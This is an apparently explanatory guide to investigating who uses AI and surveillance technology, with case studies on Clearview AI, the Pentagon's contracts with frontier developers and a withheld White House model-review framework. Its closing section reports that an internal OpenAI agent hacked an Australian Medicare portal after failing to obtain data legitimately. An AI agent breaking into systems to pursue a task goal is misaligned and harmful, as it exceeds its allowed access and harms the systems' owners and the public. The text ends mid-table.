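The 25% doesn't apply to denials in general, because BuzzFeed News asked only bodies that already appeared in the data. A denial from a town chosen at random is more likely to be true. For other investigations, a more useful figure is how often bodies whose staff had used the tool first denied it. Among those that answered yes or no, the figure is 20% (69 of 337) if all 210 remaining denials were true and 51% (279 of 547) if all were false. An investigator who asked each agency only once would have missed that share of users.

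The Logic's *Dozens of Canadian police forces have used Clearview AI facial recognition* reports that nine of the Canadian bodies had originally denied using it. Finland's National Bureau of Investigation also denied any use, then confirmed nearly 120 searches a few weeks later, according to BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Offered Free Trials To Police Around The World* (2021).

#### Why officials got it wrong

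When agencies said they had no documents about Clearview, ignorance explains many of the cases better than dishonesty, though a few officials may have lied. Techdirt's *Documents Show Hundreds Of Cops Have Run Clearview Searches* accuses some agencies of having "pretended" to have none. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, insisted that officers couldn't sign up for such a tool on their own, then searched more thoroughly and found that a few had done so in 2019 to investigate threats against schools. Officials at 34 other bodies told BuzzFeed News that staff had used Clearview without approval.

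Federal auditors ran into the same problem. The Government Accountability Office's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) describes an agency that first said its employees did not use non-federal face-recognition systems. The agency then polled its staff and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one. Of the 14 agencies that used such systems in criminal investigations, 13 did not track which ones their employees used.

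Some denials could be true even if the organisation's staff were using Clearview on free trials. The University of Minnesota said that its police had no contract with Clearview. Bank of America said it had never been a client, although the logs list more than 1,900 searches by its staff. The NYPD said it had "no institutional relationship" with the company, although its officers had run more than 11,000 searches, the most of any organisation in the logs. Similarly, the Hartford police could deny having a contract with Flock while testing its gunshot detectors.

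In several cases the answer changed only after follow-up questions led managers to ask their employees. An investigator should therefore ask both which systems an office searched and whether anyone polled the staff.

### Why free trials leave no purchase record

An ordinary purchase produces a quote, an approval, an order and an invoice, but a free trial of Clearview produced none of these. Until March 2020 almost anyone with a police or government email address could sign up without a supervisor's approval. An email to police in Lakeland, Florida, promised that installation took one minute and came with "no strings attached". The company hoped that officers who liked the software would persuade their departments to pay for it, a sales method that BuzzFeed News compares with those of Slack and Dropbox.

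The purchasing office therefore had nothing to file, and someone who requested "all contracts with Clearview" could truthfully be told there were none. The evidence was on Clearview's servers and in the officers' inboxes. Some of it may never have reached a department's computers, because NYPD officers used the app on their personal devices.

Even a paying customer's contract can leave out most of its accounts. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, bought two licences and had 17 trial accounts. A cancelled contract also doesn't prove that use has stopped. The police in Raleigh, North Carolina, ended their paid arrangement and banned the app, but some officers kept using it through free trials. In Alameda, California, officers kept using Clearview for at least two months after the city council voted to ban face recognition.

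Emails are the best public record of a trial. BuzzFeed News sent more than 140 records requests and obtained Clearview's promotional emails and its correspondence with police. An investigator looking for trials of another product could request every message from the seller's email domain, including automated sign-up messages, and the results of any staff survey. Clearview later started requiring a superior's approval and a named administrator for each trial, so its newer trials should leave more records.

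### When the logs overstate use

An institution can appear in Clearview's logs without having used the software in an investigation. Nearly a quarter of the 2,900 institutions in the February 2020 logs had no recorded log-in or had never run a search. Many others ran only tests. The police chief of Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, said he had tried two people he knew, got no matches and concluded that the software didn't work as advertised. Iowa's public defender's office, which represents people accused of crimes, said its staff had used Clearview to understand how police might use it, so simply calling the office a Clearview user would mislead readers.

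A large number of searches can also come from very few people. One officer in Tacoma, Washington, ran nearly 800 during a year-long trial. The department's spokesperson said the officer knew of no arrests that resulted.

The logs can also assign a search to the wrong organisation. They include Somerset Berkley Regional High School in Massachusetts, with one account and no more than five searches. The town's police, who appear in the same entry, first denied using face recognition, then said that a detective had received a 30-day trial. The detective's trial may well explain the whole entry, so it would be unsafe to report that the school scanned faces.

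BuzzFeed News' *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool*, the searchable list that accompanied the 2021 article, deals with these problems openly. The reporters corrected misspelled names and entries in the wrong state, and removed organisations whose existence they couldn't confirm. They published ranges instead of exact search counts, and included each organisation's response. They also warned readers that a listing did not mean that they had confirmed any use or that officials had approved it.

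### How the logs compare with police files

Three large police forces provide a check on the leaked data, because other people later obtained figures on their use of Clearview.

#### New York

The 2021 data lists more than 40 people at the NYPD. The Legal Aid Society's *FOIL Documents Reveal the Extent of NYPD’s Use of Clearview AI* (2021) describes records from the department's own files showing that about 50 members had an account or access. The records also show that several NYPD commands had used Clearview on cases and that a member of the identity theft squad had kept a list of "success stories", details that a count of searches could not reveal. Legal Aid had to sue for the documents and released them in April 2021, more than a year after the leak.

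#### Toronto

The logs list more than 3,400 searches from about 150 accounts at the Toronto police, who denied using Clearview in January 2020 but admitted it a month later. An internal police report found that officers had uploaded more than 2,800 photos, according to the CBC News article *Toronto police used Clearview AI facial recognition software in 84 investigations*. The totals are reasonably close, especially if officers searched some photos more than once.

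According to the Toronto Police Service's report, the searches contributed to 84 investigations, and 31% of the searches were attempts to identify a suspect. CBC got the report only after making an access request and then appealing.

#### The RCMP

The RCMP's figures are much harder to reconcile with Clearview's. On 29 January 2020 the force told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) that it had not used Clearview, according to the OPC's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021). The RCMP corrected this statement after news broke that someone had stolen Clearview's client list. In May it reported 78 uses (19 to identify victims, 14 to find a suspect and 45 tests on officers, other consenting people or objects), but Clearview's records showed 521 searches.

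The RCMP said that one use could involve several searches, for instance with pictures of the same child at different ages. The regulator accepted that this was conceivable but said it didn't account for the searches. The regulator could link only about 6% of them to victim identification, and the RCMP had given no explanation for about 85%.

The purchase file would have given a misleading impression of how the RCMP used Clearview. The Tyee's *RCMP Fails To Explain How It Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition* (2021) reports that the RCMP's software requisition said the licences were for child exploitation units. But the requisition gave the purpose of only two licences, and didn't show what officers did with the 17 trial accounts. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Special report* (2021), a set of questions and answers, says that the regulator couldn't tell what most of the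 searches were for. Those searches weren't necessarily improper, and the regulator says it found no evidence that the RCMP had used Clearview to monitor protesters.

The New York and Toronto figures suggest that the leaked data is broadly right about large users. They are much weaker evidence about the hundreds of organisations with only a handful of searches each, where one misfiled entry or one curious employee could account for all the recorded searches.

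### Five methods compared

Examining the product taught reporters the least about Clearview's customers. In early 2020, a source with access to the app ran more than 30 searches for BuzzFeed News, some of them with computer-generated faces. The app matched two of the artificial faces, of a woman and a girl of colour, to real people. This proves that Clearview could return a false match, but 30 searches are too few to estimate how often, and they don't show who else used the app. Clearview had also written code to connect the app to augmented-reality glasses, but that doesn't show that any officer wore them.

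The table draws on the Clearview case and the investigations in earlier sections. It lists the level each method usually reaches, though a very good document or witness can go further.

| Method | Highest level usually reached | Typical false positive | Typical false negative | Delay | Best cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public records | Used, if the body has logs | A policy or sales email passes for use | The office checks only its contracts | Weeks to years | The seller's usage report |
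| Procurement data | Bought | Unused licences pass for use | Free trials and sales through resellers | Minutes to search, but entries can appear months late | Invoices and the list of assigned accounts |
| Interviews | Used, sometimes with an effect | A witness repeats a rumour | A manager doesn't know what staff do | Days to weeks | A record made at the time |
| Leaked files | Used | A test passes for casework | The file ends too early or omits customers | Unpredictable, plus months of checking | The customer's own files |
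| Product examination | Offered | Dormant code passes for a working feature, as in the Megvii correction | The company's server hides the supplier | Hours to months | A second tester and the supplier's access logs |

The methods tend to fail in different ways, so a second method is most useful when it would catch the first one's likely mistake. GovSpend missed Clearview's free trials, and a second purchase database would probably have missed them too, but a request for officers' emails could have found them.

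### When two sources count as one

In January 2020 a reporter could have found the figure of 600 agencies in both the New York Times interview and Clearview's marketing emails. Both figures came from Clearview, so if the company had exaggerated, both would have been wrong in the same way. Documents that repeat a company's own claim therefore count as one source, however many there are.

If two sources are each wrong one time in ten and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only about one time in a hundred. But if one copied the other, both will be wrong one time in ten, so the second source adds nothing.

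The August 2019 estimate of 200 agencies probably came from Clearview too, even though it was found in the Atlanta police department's files, because the department had no obvious way to count other departments' accounts. Whether a figure is independent of the company depends more on how the person who wrote it down got it than on where an investigator found the document.

News coverage can also make one source look like several. Biometric Update's *Thousands of face biometrics searches without oversight enabled by Clearview market strategy* and ID Tech Wire both report the 69 reversed denials, but they took the number from BuzzFeed News, so the three outlets provide only one count.

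An official report may be no more independent than an agency's own statement. Ten federal agencies told GAO that they had used Clearview between April 2018 and March 2020. BuzzFeed News' *A Government Watchdog May Have Missed Clearview AI Use* identified five others that said they had not, although the leaked data listed searches by their staff. Two of the five, the Pentagon's protection force and the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators, had already told BuzzFeed News that some employees might have tried it. A GAO spokesperson replied that the agencies had reported their own use and had been able to update their answers, so GAO's report and an agency's press office count as one source on this point. Microsoft's first review reportedly had a similar weakness, because it relied on assurances from staff in Israel.

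Two sources can also be independent on one question but not on another. The leaked data lists more than 450 RCMP searches by February 2020, and the Canadian regulator later got a total of 521 from Clearview's records. The match is strong evidence that the leaked file is genuine, because whoever leaked it could not have copied the regulator's figure. It doesn't show whether Clearview counted searches correctly, because both numbers come from the company's own system. The NYPD's files are a better check on who had accounts, because the police kept those files separately from Clearview.

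An investigator can record who first observed each important fact and how. If two pieces of evidence for a fact come from the same person, database or press office, the fact still has only one source.

### How to word a finding

A finding should claim the highest level that the evidence supports. It should name the people involved and the period, and give the source of any disputed information. The examples below use evidence from BuzzFeed News, including its February 2020 report, and the Legal Aid Society.

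| Level | Safe wording | Too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | Clearview invited police in Lakeland, Florida, to try its app in November 2019 | Lakeland police tried Clearview |
| Bought | The US Air Force signed a $50,000 exploratory contract in December 2019 | The Air Force adopted Clearview |
| Available to staff | About 50 NYPD members had an account or access | Fifty NYPD officers searched for suspects |
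| Used | One Tacoma officer ran nearly 800 searches during a free trial | Tacoma police investigated 800 people |
| Used with an effect | A police captain in Senoia, Georgia, says Clearview helped identify a fraud suspect | Clearview solved a fraud case |

If the organisation disputes the evidence, the sentence that reports the evidence should include the denial: "Clearview's data lists more than 7,800 searches by the Bergen County Sheriff's Office, which denies using the software." If a search finds nothing, the report should state the place and period searched. An investigator can safely write "We found no payments to Clearview in the city's 2019 purchase data", but not "The city did not use Clearview" unless someone has also asked the officers.

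## Seeking government records on frontier developers: two cases

Clearview sold an app to police departments, often one officer at a time, but frontier developers deal with the US government on a much larger scale. The Pentagon buys their models, and in 2026 the White House set up a process for reviewing new models before release. Requesters have sued under FOIA for records of both the purchases and the reviews. The Pentagon suit produced more than 400 pages of contract documents, while the White House suit had produced almost nothing readable by early November 2026.

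### The Pentagon's agreements

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes of military AI tools. The announcements gave few details. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on the contract documents, which the news site obtained by suing with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. By September 2026 The Intercept had the original agreements and some later amendments, many of them heavily redacted.

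On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the government signed an agreement to expand OpenAI's contract. On 27 February they signed another amendment, which allowed OpenAI's models on the military's classified networks. Anthropic had refused a similar extension because, it says, the Pentagon would not accept contractual bans on using the company's models for autonomous weapons and domestic spying. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred the government from using its services. A federal judge overturned the designation in late August.

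#### What the text shows

Besides access to software, all four agreements cover information sharing. This provision lets the Pentagon give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. Google also agreed to brief officials on how US adversaries use AI.

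Engineers and policy experts from all four companies are to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which are game-like simulations of real situations. The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models, so that the military could "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better. A developer probably knows more than anyone else about its next model, but for that reason the Pentagon would struggle to check a forecast that came only from the developer.

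OpenAI's amendment of 27 February goes further by providing for company engineers to work inside the military and help its staff install and use the system. The engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including the commands that run operations. That wording permits a deployment but doesn't show that one took place. An invoice for an engineer's time or a travel record would be better evidence.

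#### What the Pentagon redacted

As the project grew, the companies took on new deliverables, but the Pentagon redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also withheld the full text of the "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's February amendment. The heading suggests that the parties wrote down some arrangement for oversight, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI can see how the military uses its models or stop a use it objects to.

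The Intercept found no such section in the documents released on Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that those companies have no oversight terms, because the government had not yet produced their agreements for the classified networks.

The redactions also leave unresolved a dispute about how the Pentagon may use OpenAI's technology. OpenAI says its signed agreement forbids using the technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* argues that the deal, as drafted, allows any use the government considers legal. OpenAI could help settle this by releasing the full contract, but it did not give the reporters a copy.

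#### From contract to use

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the terms had engineers working in lockstep with the department on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The contracts mention "warfighting", intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, but they support only a claim at the "bought" level.

Evidence of use came from other reporting. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he didn't know. If that is true, even a complete set of Anthropic's internal files might not answer the question.

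Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) announces another suit, on behalf of The War Horse, a non-profit news organisation seeking records of how senior military officials use generative AI.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

Commercial chatbots refuse some requests on safety grounds. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declined to help rank targets for drone strikes. One document the Pentagon released, contract version P00003, lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defines these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

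OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that they agreed to this language. OpenAI's spokesperson told The Intercept that the document seemed to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

There are several reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had requested only final, executed contracts and asked the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. When the reporters asked whether the version with the clause was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed contract.

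Within hours, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested there might be "wires crossing". He promised a full account of how the document had been cleared for release, but stopped responding. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

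The timing looks suspicious but fits both accounts, since OpenAI might have alerted the Pentagon to either an honest mistake or an embarrassing disclosure. The lawyer's first answer may not be independent confirmation, because the lawyer probably relied on the same Pentagon files and staff that produced the document.

The signed page of 6 February does not settle the question either. It shows that the parties agreed to some text numbered P00003, but a draft can already carry the number intended for the final amendment. An investigator would need a single file containing both the signature and the contract text.

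OpenAI's denial is broader than the Pentagon's. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which could be true even if OpenAI signed the clause on 6 February and the parties replaced it three weeks later. OpenAI said it "never agreed" to such language, which would be false in that case. Lying about this would be risky because the Pentagon has promised to hand over the executed version. That gives OpenAI's account some weight, but does not settle the matter.

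#### What the document proves

If the parties signed this text, OpenAI agreed to test and refine models that would rarely refuse military requests. The text does not prove that OpenAI delivered such a model or that anyone used it.

If the text is a rejected draft, it would prove that the Pentagon wanted such a model and put the request in writing, much as the Chinese military's purchase notices show what a buyer was looking for. It would also prove that the Pentagon released the wrong document in a lawsuit and that its lawyer vouched for that document.

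The headline's claim that the Pentagon asked for such a model holds on either account, because OpenAI itself says the department proposed the language. Neither account supports the stronger claim that OpenAI agreed to remove its safeguards. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. It could also mean a model that handles ordinary military work without refusing requests just because they mention a weapon. The document doesn't describe the requests the Pentagon had in mind.

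The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading about testing "Mission Models", but the Pentagon redacted all of its text. Outsiders therefore have to rely on statements by OpenAI and the Pentagon that the phrase was removed.

The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024 for using its articles to train ChatGPT. It disclosed the ongoing case in both articles. The lawsuit is relevant when weighing its interpretation, but the document itself came from the Pentagon. As of 8 September 2026, the Pentagon had not produced the version it calls final. A requester could also ask for the emails in which the department and OpenAI exchanged drafts, which should show who proposed the phrase and when it disappeared.

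### How the White House came to review models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models" and to write a voluntary framework for early access to them. Under the framework, developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and selected "trusted partners" would also get early access. According to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, an earlier plan had allowed 90 days of government access, and the final order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

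Ten days later the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to issue a directive that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) describes the directive as a restriction on foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut the models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls four days later. Neither the partners' names nor the reasons for choosing them became public.

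In a May letter, members of Congress asked the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cyber policy, to plan for the large number of software flaws that AI was starting to find (Office of Representative Latta, 2026). On 14 July, the White House announced a programme for this called GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which government and industry share information about flaws and coordinate repairs. A two-page press release named no participating company and cited no legal authority.

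The framework was ready by its deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An unnamed White House official would not say what was in the final version, telling the reporters that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

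### Protect Democracy's request

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to four agencies on 7 August: the cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It requested records showing the framework's text, its legal authority and the companies involved, as well as the terms, legal authority and companies for GOLD EAGLE. It also asked which search terms the agencies used and where they searched, which would help it judge a reply that no records existed.

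The request asked for expedited processing, which FOIA grants to requesters who show a compelling need. Agencies have ten days to decide whether to grant it. In the sworn *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), Protect Democracy's counsel states that the Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not acknowledge the request. The science office replied on the tenth day that it could not accept requests sent as attachments. She pasted the text into an email on 25 August, which restarted that office's legal deadlines. Requesters who need records quickly should check each agency's filing rules first.

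The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported a backlog of 144 requests for the third quarter of the fiscal year, though it received only 13 new ones and processed 110.

#### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asked a federal court in Washington to order the release of all non-exempt records by the end of the month. It argued that the information would quickly go out of date, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and each release may involve another secret review. Congress also had to decide whether to renew legal protections, due to expire on 30 September, for companies that share cyber threat information. A White House official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without those protections.

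The complaint stated that Protect Democracy did not want classified information. It asked for the rules of the process, not the benchmarks and thresholds. This was sensible because it gave the government less reason to refuse the whole request because some of the material was secret.

The science office responded quickly to the suit, releasing 132 pages by mid-September. The AI researcher and commentator Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described them as nearly all redactions. The readable parts showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussion, which was no surprise. A page count can greatly overstate how much a response like this discloses.

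On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed the request to four items: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. It no longer sought lists of every company officials had considered.

In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. They argued in a letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that Congress needed the full text while it was working on its own rules for frontier AI. Semafor had already reported in August, in *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, that some firms might not volunteer for reviews they knew too little about.

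### What sources told reporters

Reporters learned more about the framework in two days than the lawsuit revealed in two months. On 4 August officials went through it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). People briefed on the meetings then described it to journalists.

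Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials from several agencies would take part.

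*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. But The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported the same day that officials might extend the framework to open models. Both reports could be accurate if the exemption is in the framework's text and officials are considering changing it. The first two outlets may also have relied on the same people.

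Accounts like these are more useful for a document's main features than for its exact terms. A source who says that "state of the art" has no clear definition may have missed a definition, or may know that the classified threshold supplies one. The sources also did not identify the trusted partners, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify.

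Other reporting showed that reviews had begun before the framework existed. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google said on 21 July it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model. A search limited to reviews under the August framework would miss both.

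### The letter of 30 October

On Friday 30 October the cyber director's office told Protect Democracy that every record it had found was exempt. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office did this despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Protect Democracy's counsel had said she expected an agreement on a timetable. If the agreement covered only that, the government could keep to it and still withhold everything.

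Protect Democracy posted the letter on its website with a Vaughn index of the withheld records. The letter was written on behalf of all four agencies and lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny, a small site that covers AI disputes, goes through the index entry by entry in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
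|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1 (classified), 3 (other statutes), 5 (internal deliberation and legal privileges) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The index itself shows that the framework is a finished seven-page document with a title. It also shows that the government was still telling companies which trusted partners it had cleared as late as 17 September, which is good evidence that the early-access system was operating, although the index names no partner, developer or model.

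The government pointed only to the draft order from May for the legal authority behind both programmes. That draft includes a discussion with Justice Department lawyers. The government may never have written a fuller analysis, or the search may have missed one. The index lists no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, perhaps because the agencies never wrote them down or because someone else holds them.

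#### Is the framework classified?

The letter claims that releasing classified material in the records could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". This claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The executive order classified the benchmarks and the threshold but, as Axios points out, not the framework.

The remark is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the official spoke anonymously and did not literally say that the framework was unclassified. Officials may also have classified it later, which US rules allow even after someone has requested a document, though a senior official has to be involved. Or the framework may quote a classified threshold in one paragraph, in which case the government should release the rest.

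The government says it can't separate any part of the framework for release, but that claim is hard to believe. According to Axios' sources, the framework includes a disclaimer that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Disclosing that is unlikely to help an enemy. Protect Democracy could also ask when officials classified the text and whether everyone at the August meeting held a security clearance.

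#### The other exemptions

Exemption 5 is a poor fit for a final document that officials have reviewed with outside companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also requested the framework. He told The Daily Signal that the agencies involved "do not have executive privilege", which is too sweeping because courts sometimes let agencies withhold presidential communications in their own files. However, in *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a federal judge in New York ruled on 27 October that sharing a memo widely enough within the government can waive that protection. The case concerned a legal memo on military strikes against boats, and the ruling doesn't bind the court in Washington. If that court agreed with it, though, sharing a document with private companies would be an even stronger reason to find a waiver.

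The government has a better case for withholding the names of the trusted partners. It says it chose them from confidential customer lists that AI companies had submitted. Developers usually keep such lists private, and naming the organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool could make them targets. But the government itself decided which partners to clear, and some partners may have announced their access. It would be reasonable to request a list of names that were already public.

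For Exemption 3, the letter relies on the 2015 law that protects shared cyber threat information. It is doubtful that this law covers a policy the government wrote itself. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these claims when it published its account on 6 November.

### Why the contracts came out and the framework did not

The type of document probably explains part of the difference. A signed contract is a final agreement with an outside company, so the Pentagon could not easily present it as internal deliberation. The Pentagon instead cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, grounds it could apply passage by passage. Contracts also contain a lot of general language about briefings, seminars and exercises that an agency can release with little risk. The framework is only seven pages long, and the White House claimed three exemptions for all of it.

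Timing may also have mattered. The Pentagon had announced its original agreements when it signed them, and they were more than a year old by September 2026. Protect Democracy requested the framework within a week of its completion, just after the White House had decided not to publish it. Officials cited national security and the document's "evolving nature" as reasons for withholding it, according to The Daily Signal. The second reason was less convincing by 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the framework was still unpublished.

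The two agencies apparently made different choices about how much to black out, and the sensitivity of the records alone does not explain the results. The Pentagon released parts of an amendment about running OpenAI's models on classified military networks, which seems at least as sensitive as a set of review procedures. The comparison could change, since the White House records are still in dispute and a judge may order some of them released.

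The Pentagon case suggests that Protect Democracy or someone else could also request any confidentiality and intellectual property terms that developers signed for the reviews. The narrowed request did not ask for these. Fortune reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, and the executive order called for rules on both subjects during reviews. Any signed terms would be an agreement with an outside company, like the Pentagon's contracts.

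## What these methods can and cannot show about frontier developers

The Pentagon's contracts showed what four frontier developers had agreed to supply to one customer. A regulator, parliamentary committee or watchdog group that wants to oversee these companies needs to know much more, and many of the answers are available only inside the company. The table lists eight such questions and, for each, the method that comes closest to answering it without the company's help.

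| Question | Method that gets closest | Usual delay | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who are the customers, and on what terms? | Purchase data, then records requests | Days for data, months or years for contracts | Private customers and sales through resellers |
| Does any customer get weaker safeguards? | Contracts, settings and usage logs | Months, or over a year for military contracts | Redactions, and changes on the company's servers |
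| How well do the models work in use? | Interviews and customers' own tests | Weeks to months | One deployment at a time |
| What has gone wrong? | The files of the organisation harmed | Months, if it ever finds out | Incidents that no outsider has noticed |
| How does the company use its own models? | Leaks and interviews with staff | Unpredictable | Few people know, so sources are easy to trace |
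| How did it train them, and what can they do? | Published documents and product testing | From release day | Unreleased models, and whatever the company leaves out |
| Can it protect its models from theft? | Leaks, and security reviews that customers hold | Unpredictable | Customers review the product, not the laboratory |
| How much power and water does it use? | Permits and utility records | Weeks to months | Totals for a site, not for a model |

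The methods work best where a company needs money or permission from a public body, because the paperwork ends up in a public file. A developer rarely needs public money or permission to train a model or use it internally.

### Customers: the university licences

In December 2025 Bloomberg reviewed purchase orders and found that OpenAI had sold more than 700,000 ChatGPT licences to around 35 universities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Has Sold 700K ChatGPT Licenses to American Colleges*. That is an average of about 20,000 per university, but the size of the purchases probably varies widely. The University of Illinois's *ChatGPT Edu arrives at U of I* (2025) describes a purchase of only 1,000 licences.

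The total is a minimum, because private universities' purchase records aren't readily available. OpenAI says on its website that more than 300 colleges and universities partner with it, over eight times the number in the purchase orders. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's may be more recent or include universities abroad, and a "partner" may not have bought anything.

Purchase orders don't show how many students ever logged in. The Illinois page also mentions a full security risk assessment of the product, which one of the university's managers said involved "extensive collaboration" with the vendor. If the university kept OpenAI's answers, they might reveal more about the company's security than any contract would. But the university could withhold sensitive parts, and the assessment probably covers the product it bought, not how OpenAI guards its models' weights.

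Records requests can reveal purchases by far smaller customers. The Australian Department of Finance released an invoice for one member of parliament's ChatGPT Plus subscription, which cost US$22 for one month.

Australian records also show which officials a developer is approaching. The Department of Finance wrote its *Ministerial Meeting Brief* for the finance minister's September 2025 meeting with OpenAI's strategy chief, which OpenAI had requested to discuss AI projects and "strategic investment opportunities". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released emails from August 2025 in a public disclosure log, even though their subject line was "Confidential briefing". In one, an OpenAI employee tells an official whose quotes will appear in the press release about the company's new Australian office.

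### Safeguards and performance

It is harder to find out whether a customer gets weaker safeguards. The Pentagon document with the "minimal refusal rates" clause hasn't settled the question, because OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that they agreed to it. Even an undisputed contract would not show what the model refuses today, since the developer may be able to change that on its own servers without amending the contract.

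If usage logs show a public body's chatbot answering a request that the public version declines, that is evidence that the two differ. A newer model or slightly different wording could also explain the result, so an investigator should compare several requests, preferably on the same day.

Interviews and customers' own tests can show how well a model works for one organisation. Combining many such cases gives a wider picture, but it is skewed towards public bodies because outsiders can request their files. A model that drafts letters well in a city hall may fail at a bank, and outsiders might never hear about it.

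### Power and water

Suppose a frontier developer plans a data centre outside the fictional town of Harlow Ferry and asks officials to sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement may stop the officials from talking about the project, but an investigator can still request the building and air-pollution permits. Requesting them by street address is safest, because the applicant may be a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

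A data center's air permit may list its backup generators. Their capacity suggests how large the site is but not how much electricity it uses. If the town owns the water utility, its bills record how much water the site used, though the company may argue that the figure is a trade secret. Even complete utility bills don't show how much of the water or power went into training a particular model.

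### The Medicare breach

A records request returns only what a public body holds. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not find out until September.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, it hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

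| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a request to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, might have found |
|---|---|---|
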